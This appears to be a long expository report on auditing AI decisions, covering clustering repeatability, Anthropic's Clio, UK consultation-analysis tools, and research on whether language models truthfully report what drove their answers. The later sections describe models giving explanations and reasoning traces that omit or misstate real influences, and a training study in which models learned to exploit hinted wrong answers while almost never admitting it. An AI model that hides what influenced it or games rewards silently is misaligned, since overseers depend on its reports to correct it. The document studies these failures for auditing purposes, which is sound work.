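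*TriTopic* (2026) reports that agreement between runs of standard text-grouping software is often only about 0.72, where 1 means identical groupings. The paper promotes a rival method, which is a reason for caution, but other measurements also show large differences between runs. *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models* (2024) compared runs with different seeds on about 38,000 Twitter biographies, using a related measure on which 1 also means identical and 0 means chance agreement. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older method that treats each document as a mixture of topics, averaged 0.25. Groupings based on embeddings were much more consistent, scoring 0.79 with a language model's embeddings and 0.91 with those of an older method, Doc2vec.

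*Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* attributes BERTopic's variation to the steps that compress and group the embeddings. It treats k-means as repeatable once the analyst has chosen k, but the example of the four customers shows that the analyst also has to fix the starting centres.

Fixing the seed makes every run identical, which also hides how unstable the grouping is. An auditor should therefore use the logged seed to check the record, then try other seeds to see how many items change groups. Items that often move don't clearly belong to any one group, and an analyst could log how often each one moved.

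### Describing groups by simple rules

A customer who asks why they are in group 3 won't learn much from "your point is nearest to centre 3", because the distance combines every column. In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020), Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues proposed replacing the groups with ones that anyone can find by answering a few yes-or-no questions. Each question compares one column with a fixed value, such as "Is your income at most €35,000?" The questions form a threshold tree with exactly one endpoint per group, so a tree for k groups needs only k − 1 questions.

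The software builds the tree from an ordinary k-means grouping. It looks for a question that separates at least two of the centres and sends as few customers as possible to the opposite side from their own centre. It then repeats the search on each side until each side contains only one centre. For the four customers, the income question reproduces the best grouping exactly. Usually, though, the boundaries between k-means groups depend on several columns at once, so the tree has to move some customers into another group, which raises the summed squared distance.

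For two groups, a single well-chosen question always keeps the cost within a fixed multiple of the best possible. The guarantee weakens as the number of groups, k, grows. *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021) notes that the original algorithm guarantees a k-means cost of at most a constant times k² times the cost of the starting grouping. Later algorithms improve on that, but Dasgupta and colleagues proved that for some data every such tree raises the cost by a factor that grows at least as fast as log k. These are worst-case results, but a lender can calculate both costs for its own customers and log the difference, which would show an auditor how much the simple rules distort the original groups.

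The method suits data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income. It helps much less with text, because a condition like "coordinate 412 is below 0.03" is meaningless to the person who wrote the comment. Systems that group text usually have a language model describe the groups instead.

### Anthropic's Clio

Anthropic built Clio to find out how people use its assistant, Claude, without employees having to read everyone's conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in unusual detail. One version of Claude summarises each conversation in answer to a set question, such as what task the user wants done. The all-mpnet-base-v2 model turns the summaries into points, and k-means groups them. A stronger version of Claude then names each cluster after seeing 50 random summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside. Further steps sort the clusters into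 broader categories.

The paper gives the prompts, the model versions and the dates of the data, but Anthropic withholds k because it could reveal how much coordinated abuse someone could attempt before it appeared as a separate cluster in Clio. Outsiders couldn't repeat the analysis even with k, because the conversations are private. For ordinary research, Anthropic also discards clusters with too few users or conversations, so the published results leave out rare uses. Its safety staff work without this threshold. They may be looking for near-identical conversations, as when Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts.

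Sampling and summarizing can also change how much weight inputs get before grouping. Some of the analyses sampled conversations, which gave each one an equal chance of being included. Others sampled Claude's replies and then kept one per conversation, which made long conversations more likely to appear. When a long conversation covered several topics, its summary sometimes left out some requests and typically kept the more harmful ones. A conversation with nine requests for recipes and one dangerous request could therefore end up in a cluster about the dangerous one.

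Tamkin and colleagues checked each step by hand. Of 200 summaries, 96% were accurate. Across 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there. Nearly all cluster names were accurate, including 99% of those for ordinary conversations.

Anthropic's researchers also generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it matched 84%. These figures are less impressive than they sound because Clio was given the list of correct topics and only had to sort its own small clusters into them. When it had to create the broad categories itself, it put many questions about geopolitics into "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". That category is accurate in a sense, but someone studying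 political uses of Claude would not think to look there. Anthropic treats the clusters as leads for further investigation and does not ban accounts based on a cluster alone.

### Sorting public consultations

The British government uses AI to group responses to its public consultations. It runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Consult, the software from the Incubator for AI, sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Consult proposes a list of themes, officials edit it, and a language model then marks which themes each response mentions. A response can mention several themes, so the groups overlap.

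In the disability benefits evaluation, 125 people checked the themes Consult assigned to 87,738 responses. The Incubator used the F1 score to measure agreement. The score falls when the software misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If Consult marks themes A and B and the reviewer marks A, B and C, the score is 0.8. The average score was 0.816 between Consult and a single reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

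The comparison favours Consult, though, because every reviewer started from its answer and changed only what they disagreed with. If Consult marks theme A, one reviewer adds B and another adds C, Consult scores 0.67 against either reviewer, but the two reviewers score 0.5 against each other, even if both additions are right. Reviewers also took a median of 19 seconds per response, so some may have accepted choices they would not have made themselves. The results for the campaign responses are harder to explain. When two people reviewed each response, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, slightly below the 0.48 they scored against each other. In a later round with one reviewer, it scored 0.86.

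Better evidence comes from the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), because some of its human analysts never saw the software's answers. In this blind test, CAT found 75% of the themes that people had found (124 of 165), and its F1 score for matching themes to responses was 0.75. When reviewers started from CAT's output, the figures were 90% and 0.93. The department acknowledges that people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. This may explain some of the gap, but it's unclear how much, because the two tests covered different questions and CAT used newer models for some of the later ones. The blind figures are the better measure of how CAT performs without help.

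Half of CAT's themes in the blind test matched none of the human ones. Some may be real themes that people missed or thought too minor to list, and others may be inventions. The department did not distinguish between the two, and it used a language model to decide which themes matched. Human analysts also often disagreed with one another. On ten questions where the department could compare both kinds of agreement, analysts agreed with one another at 0.52 and with CAT at 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

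CAT users can trace each final theme back to the earlier themes that the software merged into it, which gives them an audit trail of the grouping. They can also read the language model's comment justifying each theme, but that is a self-report. Neither shows how well a response fits its theme, as its distance to the centre of a cluster would. The department tried using the probability the model gave to its own answer, but this was close to 1 every time, even when reviewers thought the answer was wrong.

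### When a repeatable grouping is still the wrong one

With a complete record, someone who objects to a grouping can check it and test alternatives. The road campaigners could re-run the council's analysis, check whether their letters are near-copies, and show how the result changes if each letter counts as one comment. The council would then have to defend its counting rule in public.

Neither the record nor a perfect stability score can show that the council chose the right groups. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested whether stable results are also correct, using artificial documents generated from known topics. The researchers ran LDA 50 times on each collection and found that the topics from different runs were generally more like one another than like the true topics.

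Real comments usually have no true list of themes to compare against. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations with Claude as "fundamentally a continuous manifold", meaning that types blend into one another without clear gaps, so k-means draws boundaries where none exist. The Department for Transport found that some past consultations had used a single theme, "Benefits (general)", where CAT listed several specific benefits. Either list could be right, depending on what the minister needs to decide.

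The same problem arises with the lender's four customers. With income in tens of thousands, grouping by income scores best on the measure the software optimizes, and with enough starts the software will find that grouping almost every time. Grouping by missed payments may still be more useful for predicting who will repay, but the lender can only find out by waiting to see which customers do.

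## Asking a language model what it weighed most

The quickest way to find out what a language model relied on is to ask it. The lender could instruct the model to name the factor that counted most, and could then store the answer in the log beside the score. This adds very little processing, whereas a computed attribution takes many extra runs. But the answer is only more text from the model, so someone has to check it against what the model does.

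A reported weight is the importance of an input according to the model's own answer. A revealed weight is the importance researchers estimate from the model's choices, usually by regression. If the two differ, the model's self-report doesn't match its behaviour.

### Estimating weights from choices

Suppose a health service uses a language model to choose between pairs of drugs. Each drug has a low, medium or high level of efficacy, safety, adherence (how reliably patients keep taking it) and durability (how long the effect lasts). A researcher gives the model several hundred pairs, records its choices and fits this formula to them:

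logit(p) = b₀ + Σ_f b_f × d_f

Here p is the probability that the model chooses drug A, and logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. d_f is the number of levels by which A is ahead of B on attribute f, from −2 to 2. Software finds the values of b that make the recorded choices most probable. Each b_f is the revealed weight of one attribute, and b₀ measures any general leaning towards the option labelled A. Lenders use the same method to derive scorecard points from records of whether past loans were repaid.

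With invented weights, and no leaning towards either label, one choice might look like this:

| Attribute | Revealed weight | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.2 | Medium | Low | 1 | 1.2 |
| Efficacy | 0.9 | High | Low | 2 | 1.8 |
| Durability | 0.7 | Low | High | −2 | −1.4 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 1.6 |

With a total of 1.6, the model has an 83% chance of choosing drug A. Safety has the largest weight, but efficacy contributes more to this choice (1.8 against 1.2) because A is two levels ahead on efficacy and only one ahead on safety. If the drugs were equally effective, the total would fall to −0.2 and the model would choose B slightly more often than A. If they were equally safe, the total would be 0.4, still in A's favour.

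A model that answers "safety" is therefore right about its general weights but wrong about this case. A log field called "most important factor" is ambiguous unless the question specifies whether it is about the model's general weights or the particular case.

Abstract values are harder to handle because they have no levels to subtract. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol that ranks them instead. Researchers get a stated ranking by asking a model which value is more important in every pair drawn from a set of 16. They get a revealed ranking by having the model choose actions in 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the rejected one, and researchers rank the values from these results using Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players. An action usually has several values behind it, so a value can rise in the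 ranking because it often appears alongside a stronger one.

### The attribute a model names

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares named and inferred drivers for four model families: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. It tests each in a "thinking" setting, which encourages the model to reason in writing before it answers, and in a "non-thinking" setting.

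The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Every option had four graded attributes, and each option in a pair was better on at least one of them, so every choice involved a trade-off. Freedman and Toni used vague aims, such as the best five-year outcome for patients, so that no choice was plainly correct. For each subject and setting, they fitted weights to the choices on 400 pairs and tested the weights on 100 new pairs. Each pair appeared in four versions, with the options swapped and the attributes in different orders, and the model answered each version three times. It had to reply in one line with its choice and the attribute most important to that choice, for example "A. Safety."

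The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices. A rule that counted every attribute equally predicted 69.2%, so the models consistently favoured some attributes. But the attribute a model named matched the most influential attribute inferred from the fitted weights in only 61.0% of cases.

When Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random. Results for the real attributes varied widely. GPT-5-mini in its thinking setting named the inferred driver in 85.2% of policy choices, while GPT-5-nano in its non-thinking setting named it in 36.8% of software choices, even though the fitted weights predicted 86.5% of those choices. The GPT and Qwen models all did better in the thinking setting on every subject. Ministral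 did worse, but its two settings are separately trained versions of the model, and the thinking version's choices were also harder to predict.

It is hard to judge how bad 61.0% is, because a perfect score was out of reach and guessing works better than the one in four that four attributes suggest. In about a fifth of cases, the fitted weights predicted the wrong option, so the inferred driver was an attribute that favoured the option the model had rejected. No sensible reason for the actual choice could match it, which limits the best possible score to about 80%. Someone who knew which option had won could guess by naming an attribute on which it was ahead, and often there are only one or two. If the levels were drawn evenly, naming one of those at random would match the inferred driver roughly half the time. The models' score is then less than halfway from an informed guess to the best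 possible score.

The cases where the two answers differed are better evidence. Freedman and Toni took 314 of these cases from three non-thinking settings, one for each subject, and removed one attribute at a time.

| Change to the options | Choice changed: inferred driver | Choice changed: named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set it to "medium" for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

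Some of these changes are due to chance. Across all the settings, two runs of the same problem gave different choices about 27% of the time when only the order or the random sampling differed. Chance affects both columns, so it can't easily explain the gap between them. But it does make the named attribute look weaker, because removing that attribute may have changed few choices beyond those that would have changed anyway. An auditor with time to investigate only one attribute should pick it based on the model's past choices rather than the model's own answer about what it weighed most.

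Freedman and Toni also had the same model score each attribute from 0 to 1 for how decisive it was, in a fresh conversation that didn't include the choice. The top-scoring attribute matched the inferred driver in 61.3% of cases, almost exactly as often as the direct answer did. The scores varied less from run to run, but they matched the model's behaviour no better.

### Whether the fitted weights are a fair standard

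The fitted weights are estimates, so a mismatch between them and the model's self-report could come from an error in the regression. Freedman and Toni acknowledge this and don't claim that the regression identifies what actually drove the model's output.

Many mismatches come from close calls. If efficacy contributed 1.8 and safety 1.7, naming safety would hardly be wrong. In a further analysis, Freedman and Toni counted only contributions in favour of the option the model had chosen. The named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The second figure probably makes the models' answers look more reliable than they are, because the clearest cases include those where the chosen option was ahead on only one attribute and there was nothing else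 sensible to name.

The regression also assumes that contributions add up, and that being two levels ahead counts twice as much as being one level ahead. Freedman and Toni tested one alternative that drops the second assumption, and another that drops both and estimates a separate probability for each combination of differences. Any two of the three versions picked the same driver in at least 92% of cases, and the attribute the model named still matched the driver in 60% to 61%. The choice of regression might account for a few percentage points of the mismatch, but not all 39. The pattern also held for two models choosing between plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, with six attributes instead of four. Fitted weights predicted 84.7% and 89.0% of their choices, and the named attribute matched the driver in 64.4% and 56.0%.

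A model could still make its choices without using anything like weights. A revealed weight describes behaviour, and the removal tests check that description against more behaviour. This description is enough for an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the result, but an engineer can learn little from it about what happens inside the network.

Real files are harder to analyze than these invented options because inputs such as income and rent are correlated, and their effects are as hard to separate with a regression as with a computed attribution. The lender could make up applications in which income and rent vary separately, as Freedman and Toni did with their attributes, but some of those applicants would be improbable.

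### The document a model names

When a model works from a file of documents, an auditor may want to know which one mattered most. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked Llama-3.1-70B this, an openly available model from Meta, using a dataset called GroupQA. Naphade's dataset contains 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each question comes with an average of about nine web passages, with some on each side.

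For 200 of the questions, the model received all the passages and had to give the number of the one whose removal would have the most impact. Naphade then removed the passages one at a time and measured how much the probability of a "yes" changed. The model had picked the passage with the largest effect 26% of the time. Guessing among nine passages would be right about 11% of the time, so the answers contained some information, but a log based on them would contain the wrong passage about three times out of four.

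This probably overstates the failure, because removing passages one at a time works poorly when several make the same point. The largest effect may also be only slightly larger than the next. Naphade counted near misses as misses and did not report how many there were.

Other experiments on GroupQA found influences that a model couldn't report by naming one passage. Naphade gave four models up to ten passages that all opposed their initial answer, using either distinct passages or paraphrases of a single passage.

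| Model | Changed its answer: distinct passages | Changed its answer: paraphrases of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Repetition changed more answers than distinct evidence did in all four models. For Llama, distinct passages had more effect when there were only one or two, but repetition had more as the number grew. The effect weakened when the model already had a passage on each side. When Llama had one passage for its initial answer and one against, it was 3.5% more likely to keep that answer if the supporting passage came first.

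If the council that received six near-copies of one campaign letter passed the comments straight to a model, the model's choice of the most important comment would not reveal the campaign's influence. To measure that influence, the council would have to remove all six copies together.

### Newer models and suggestions from users

Llama-3.1-70B came out in July 2024 and is weak by current standards, so newer models might report more accurately what influenced them. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven leading models, some only weeks old. It used suggestions from a user instead of documents, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Naphade's.

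Zhou and colleagues asked the model 1,708 factual questions, each with a remark such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They wrote two versions of each question, one with a correct suggestion and one with a wrong suggestion. The model had to end its reply with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none". To find out whether a suggestion had mattered, they asked the same question four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of those four runs. They counted it as having no influence if the model rejected it, or gave the same answer in at least three of the four runs.

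| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of crediting suggestions that had changed its answers (first column), but it credited suggestions almost as often when they had made no difference. GPT-5.5 did best overall, with an average success rate of 66% across the two kinds of case (55% and 77%), compared with 50% for guessing. The two newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, rarely credited suggestions that had made no difference, but they left out most of the ones that had changed their answers.

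Newer models were harder to influence. Claude Opus 5.5 had 126 influential cases, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had 897 on the same questions. Opus therefore left an influence uncredited in few of its answers, but a user who read "none" couldn't tell which ones.

Accuracy also depended on where the information came from. When Zhou and colleagues planted an answer key in the instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro credited it in 92% of the cases where it influenced the answer. It credited a user's suggestion in only 8% of the cases where the suggestion influenced the answer. Qwen3-8B credited the result of a web search in 94% of the cases where it influenced the answer, but also in 49% of those where it didn't. A lender that has checked its model's reports about one kind of input can't assume that they are equally accurate about another.

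Perhaps the models didn't treat a hesitant remark as "information". Zhou and colleagues gave the open models a stricter instruction, to name only things whose absence would have changed their answer, but it did not help.

### The priorities of models used as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated revealed weights for 21 such judges. Each judge chose between the answers in 50,013 pairs and separately compared them on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. A regression like the one for the drugs then estimated how much each attribute counted towards the judge's overall choices. The differences d_f were the judge's own comparisons, so the method separates how a judge compares the answers on an attribute from how much weight it gives that attribute.

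Cao and colleagues excluded two judges that were strongly biased by the order of the answers. Among the rest, pairs of judges agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons even when they had picked different winners. In one case, eight judges preferred one home-workout plan and eleven preferred the other. All nineteen judged the second plan more specific, and all eighteen that answered consistently about insight judged the first more insightful.

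Their weights differed much more. The average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.609, where 1 would be a perfect match in how they rose and fell. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. When Cao and colleagues estimated a judge's weights separately from each half of its choices, the two sets had a correlation between 0.911 and 0.986, after a standard correction for using only half the data. This partly answers the worry that revealed weights are a product of the regression, because an accident of the sample would not appear in both halves. The regression could still divide weight wrongly between attributes that usually go together, such as correctness and factual accuracy.

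Listing criteria in a model's instructions may not determine how much weight it gives each one. Cao and colleagues gave language model judges a list of the six attributes that best predicted a set of reference verdicts. On Qwen3.5-4B, the list made the judge agree with the reference verdicts more often, but its fitted weights moved further from the ones that would reproduce them. A log of the full instructions therefore shows which criteria the model received, but not how much each one counted.

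Another option is to do the weighing outside the model. Cao and colleagues had each judge compare the answers attribute by attribute, then combined the comparisons using a formula with weights fitted to the reference verdicts. On new pairs, average agreement with the reference verdicts rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The lender could similarly have the language model rate each part of an application and use a scorecard to add up the ratings. Anyone could then read the weights without asking the model, although the ratings would still come from a process that nobody can read.

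### How well people know their own weights

Loan officers and doctors also give reasons for their decisions, so the accuracy of people's explanations is a useful comparison. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what determines most of their choices, and mostly infer their explanations afterwards. Around the same time, Paul Slovic and others fitted weights to the judgements of experts, such as stockbrokers, and compared the fitted weights with those the experts stated.

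Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, say that earlier tests on everyday choices had mixed results and often used flawed methods. Many used small groups of students and assumed that everyone chooses by adding up weighted attributes. People often take shortcuts instead, such as considering only one attribute, so someone who accurately reported a shortcut could have looked mistaken.

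In the new studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options varied on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic for the homes. Participants then rated how much each attribute had counted. The researchers fitted several possible rules to each person's choices, including common shortcuts, and found that only 40% of people used the full weighted sum. They then correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones.

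The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

These results come from conditions that favoured accurate self-reports. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and about half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without those people, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82. Individuals' self-reports ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured, including how insightful people believed themselves to be, explained much of the variation. A lender therefore couldn't identify the officers with reliable self-reports by asking who felt sure of their reasons.

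People also have trouble putting their preferences into words for someone else to act on. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants made a series of choices and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They then chose between an agent that used their instructions and one that used their past choices. They picked the agent that matched them better no more often than chance.

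These correlations cannot be compared with the 61.0% for language models, because Morris and colleagues asked people for nine general weights after a hundred choices, whereas Freedman and Toni asked models for the driver of each case. Someone whose reported weights correlate at 0.86 with their fitted ones could still name the wrong driver for many close choices.

The human research offers a test that would suit models. People could report their weights accurately without any inside knowledge, by inferring them from their own choices as a stranger would. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for estimating the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' on average, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though only the observers were paid for accuracy. Observers who were similar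 to the participant in age and background did no better than others. So people seem to know something about their own weights that their choices don't show.

The evidence that language models have this advantage is much weaker. In Freedman and Toni's study, scores from a fresh conversation, where the model had not just made the choice, matched the inferred driver as often as the reasons given with the choice. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that all but the smallest of the Qwen3 models they tested reported their weights better than chance before any special training. The researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. A model that favours safe drugs and answers "safety" may be right only because most writing about drugs treats safety as important, and another model trained on similar text could have given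 the same answer. To prevent this, Plunkett and colleagues had earlier trained models on randomly generated preferences, which common sense can't predict.

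## Written explanations and reasoning traces as records

A one-word answer such as "safety" gives a reader very little information, so people more often ask a language model to explain its answers in prose. Suppose the lender's model works through the applicant's file in writing before it gives a score. That text is a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought. If the lender later asks why the model gave a score of 48, the reply is an explanation written after the answer.

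The explanation is more convenient to keep in an audit trail than the trace, because it is short and the lender can have the model address it to the applicant. But it can't have caused the score, because the score already existed. A trace can help cause the answer, because a language model computes each new piece of text from all the text before it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers changed models' answers by inserting text into their traces. Earlier experiments, summarised in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), found that how much an answer depends on the trace varies with the task.

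Traces also serve as records of what AI agents do. Agents can take many actions without supervision, and checking those actions directly takes a lot of work, so overseers rely on the traces instead.

### Predicting the model's next decision

A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case, a property researchers call simulatability. Someone who reads that the model refused an applicant because of high debts should expect it to be more likely to approve the same applicant with lower debts.

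Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used it to test 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They drew 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. One dataset contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The other six describe people such as patients, employees and bank customers, and the two cases in each of their pairs differed in one or two facts, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Both cases came from the dataset, so the researchers did not have to invent improbable people.

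The model under test answered a yes-or-no question about the first case, such as whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, saw both cases and the first answer, and predicted how the tested model would answer the second case. The predictor then made the prediction again with the explanation in front of it. Mayne and colleagues averaged the results of five predictors and calculated the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

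NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The NSG is therefore 0.0955 / 0.2750, or 34.7%, which means the explanations reduced the predictors' errors by about a third.

All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, both small open models. Size made no clear difference among the commercial models. The subject mattered more, with NSG averaging 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30.4%.

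No explanation could have reached 100%, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen 3 32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who knew the model's most common answer to every question would reach 77.8%. The explanations reached 35.6%, so this randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

The benefit also depends on how strong the predictor is. The two strongest predictors were right almost 80% of the time without explanations, and the explanations closed about a quarter of their remaining gap. For the three weaker predictors, it was about a third. Some of this gain came from correcting a bias, since predictors without an explanation expected the tested model to change its answer far too often. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. An auditor with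 a better predictor would probably learn less from the same explanations.

Mayne and colleagues also compared explanations with reasoning traces from the Qwen 3 models, whose complete traces they could extract. The explanations helped predictors more, even though the traces were over five times as long (722 words on average, against 135). One likely reason is that the models were asked to give the important factors in their explanations, while in a trace those factors can be hard to find among everything else the model considered.

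A predictable model can still be inaccurate. Gemma 3 4B had the highest NSG of all, but it averaged only 52.6% accuracy on the six datasets with known answers, hardly better than a coin toss. A lender could therefore file excellent explanations of decisions that are often wrong.

### Borrowed explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the first case.

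In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet mentioned low pay, a junior post, age and education. In the second case, the employee had more education and had been in the job longer, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors were right when given the explanation from the model they were predicting and wrong when given the other model's.

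Across all the cases, the difference was much smaller. The leading GPT-5 models had an average NSG of 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. A model's own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some special access to their own workings, but borrowed explanations still provided about 90% of the benefit. Most of an explanation's usefulness therefore seems to come from what any competent model would write about the case once it knew the answer.

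### A principle that failed when the genders changed

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors make a wrong prediction after it. The rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. These rates somewhat overstate the harm because they include cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

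In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car could avoid hitting four men only by swerving into four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, so that going straight would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way on this question.

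An auditor who saw only the first decision would find a reasonable principle and no sign that gender mattered. The second decision contradicts that principle, and both choices fit a preference for sparing women. Each model answered each version only once, so ruling out chance would take repeated runs, although the similar result from Claude makes chance a less likely explanation.

Mayne and colleagues did not find that models systematically hide the influence of sensitive characteristics. In the income data, highly misleading explanations were about equally common whether or not race, sex or age differed between the two cases. In the breast cancer data, such explanations were 1.83 times as common when the patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. The models seem to have described their use of technical facts less accurately. These averages can still obscure individual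 failures. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained its prediction of someone's income without mentioning race or marital status, but changed the prediction when those facts changed.

Confidence ratings may help auditors decide which explanations to check. When Claude Opus 4.5 rated its confidence as high, its explanation raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for medium confidence and 2.9 for low. For the other commercial models, the gain was similarly smaller at medium confidence than at high. Across all the models, though, answers given with high confidence were no more likely to be correct.

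### Influences that traces leave out

In an older line of research, researchers plant a known influence in the question and check whether the model mentions it. This work began with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. According to Young, they attributed a suggested answer to an authority, or gave the model worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. Both tricks changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning gave other reasons and never mentioned the tricks.

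In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the idea to models trained to write long traces. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a user's suggestion or a visual pattern marking an option. Others gave the model information it shouldn't have used. If the answer changed to match the hint, the researchers checked whether the trace acknowledged it:

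mention rate = (changed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that changed to match the hint)

Suppose a model answers 400 questions correctly without a hint, and a misleading hint changes 100 of those answers. If 25 of the 100 traces acknowledge the hint, the mention rate is 25%. The other 300 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on the answers for the traces to acknowledge. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints on questions that the model had answered correctly, so a changed answer is less likely to be the model's own mistake. It also uses open-ended questions, so a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

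Chen and colleagues found a mention rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long trace may still omit what influenced the answer. In a further experiment, training rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

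Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so Chen's low figures don't apply to every model. The rates also depend partly on how acknowledgement is judged. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

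The answer that users see often leaves out more than the trace does. In a keyword search, Young found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. A keyword can appear without a real admission, so the first figure is probably too high, but the gap is large. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports an extreme case in which DeepSeek-V3.2 acknowledged a user's suggestion in its trace but not in its answer 80 times out of 82. A lender that stores only the text shown to the applicant could therefore discard the only text that mentions the influence. The lender may not be able to keep the full trace, since companies that rent out models often withhold it.

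### Preferences found in emails and files

In most of these tests, the hint is part of the question. The lender's model instead gets much of its material from search software, and a bank statement contains no explicit conclusion for the model to adopt. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether these differences affect what traces record.

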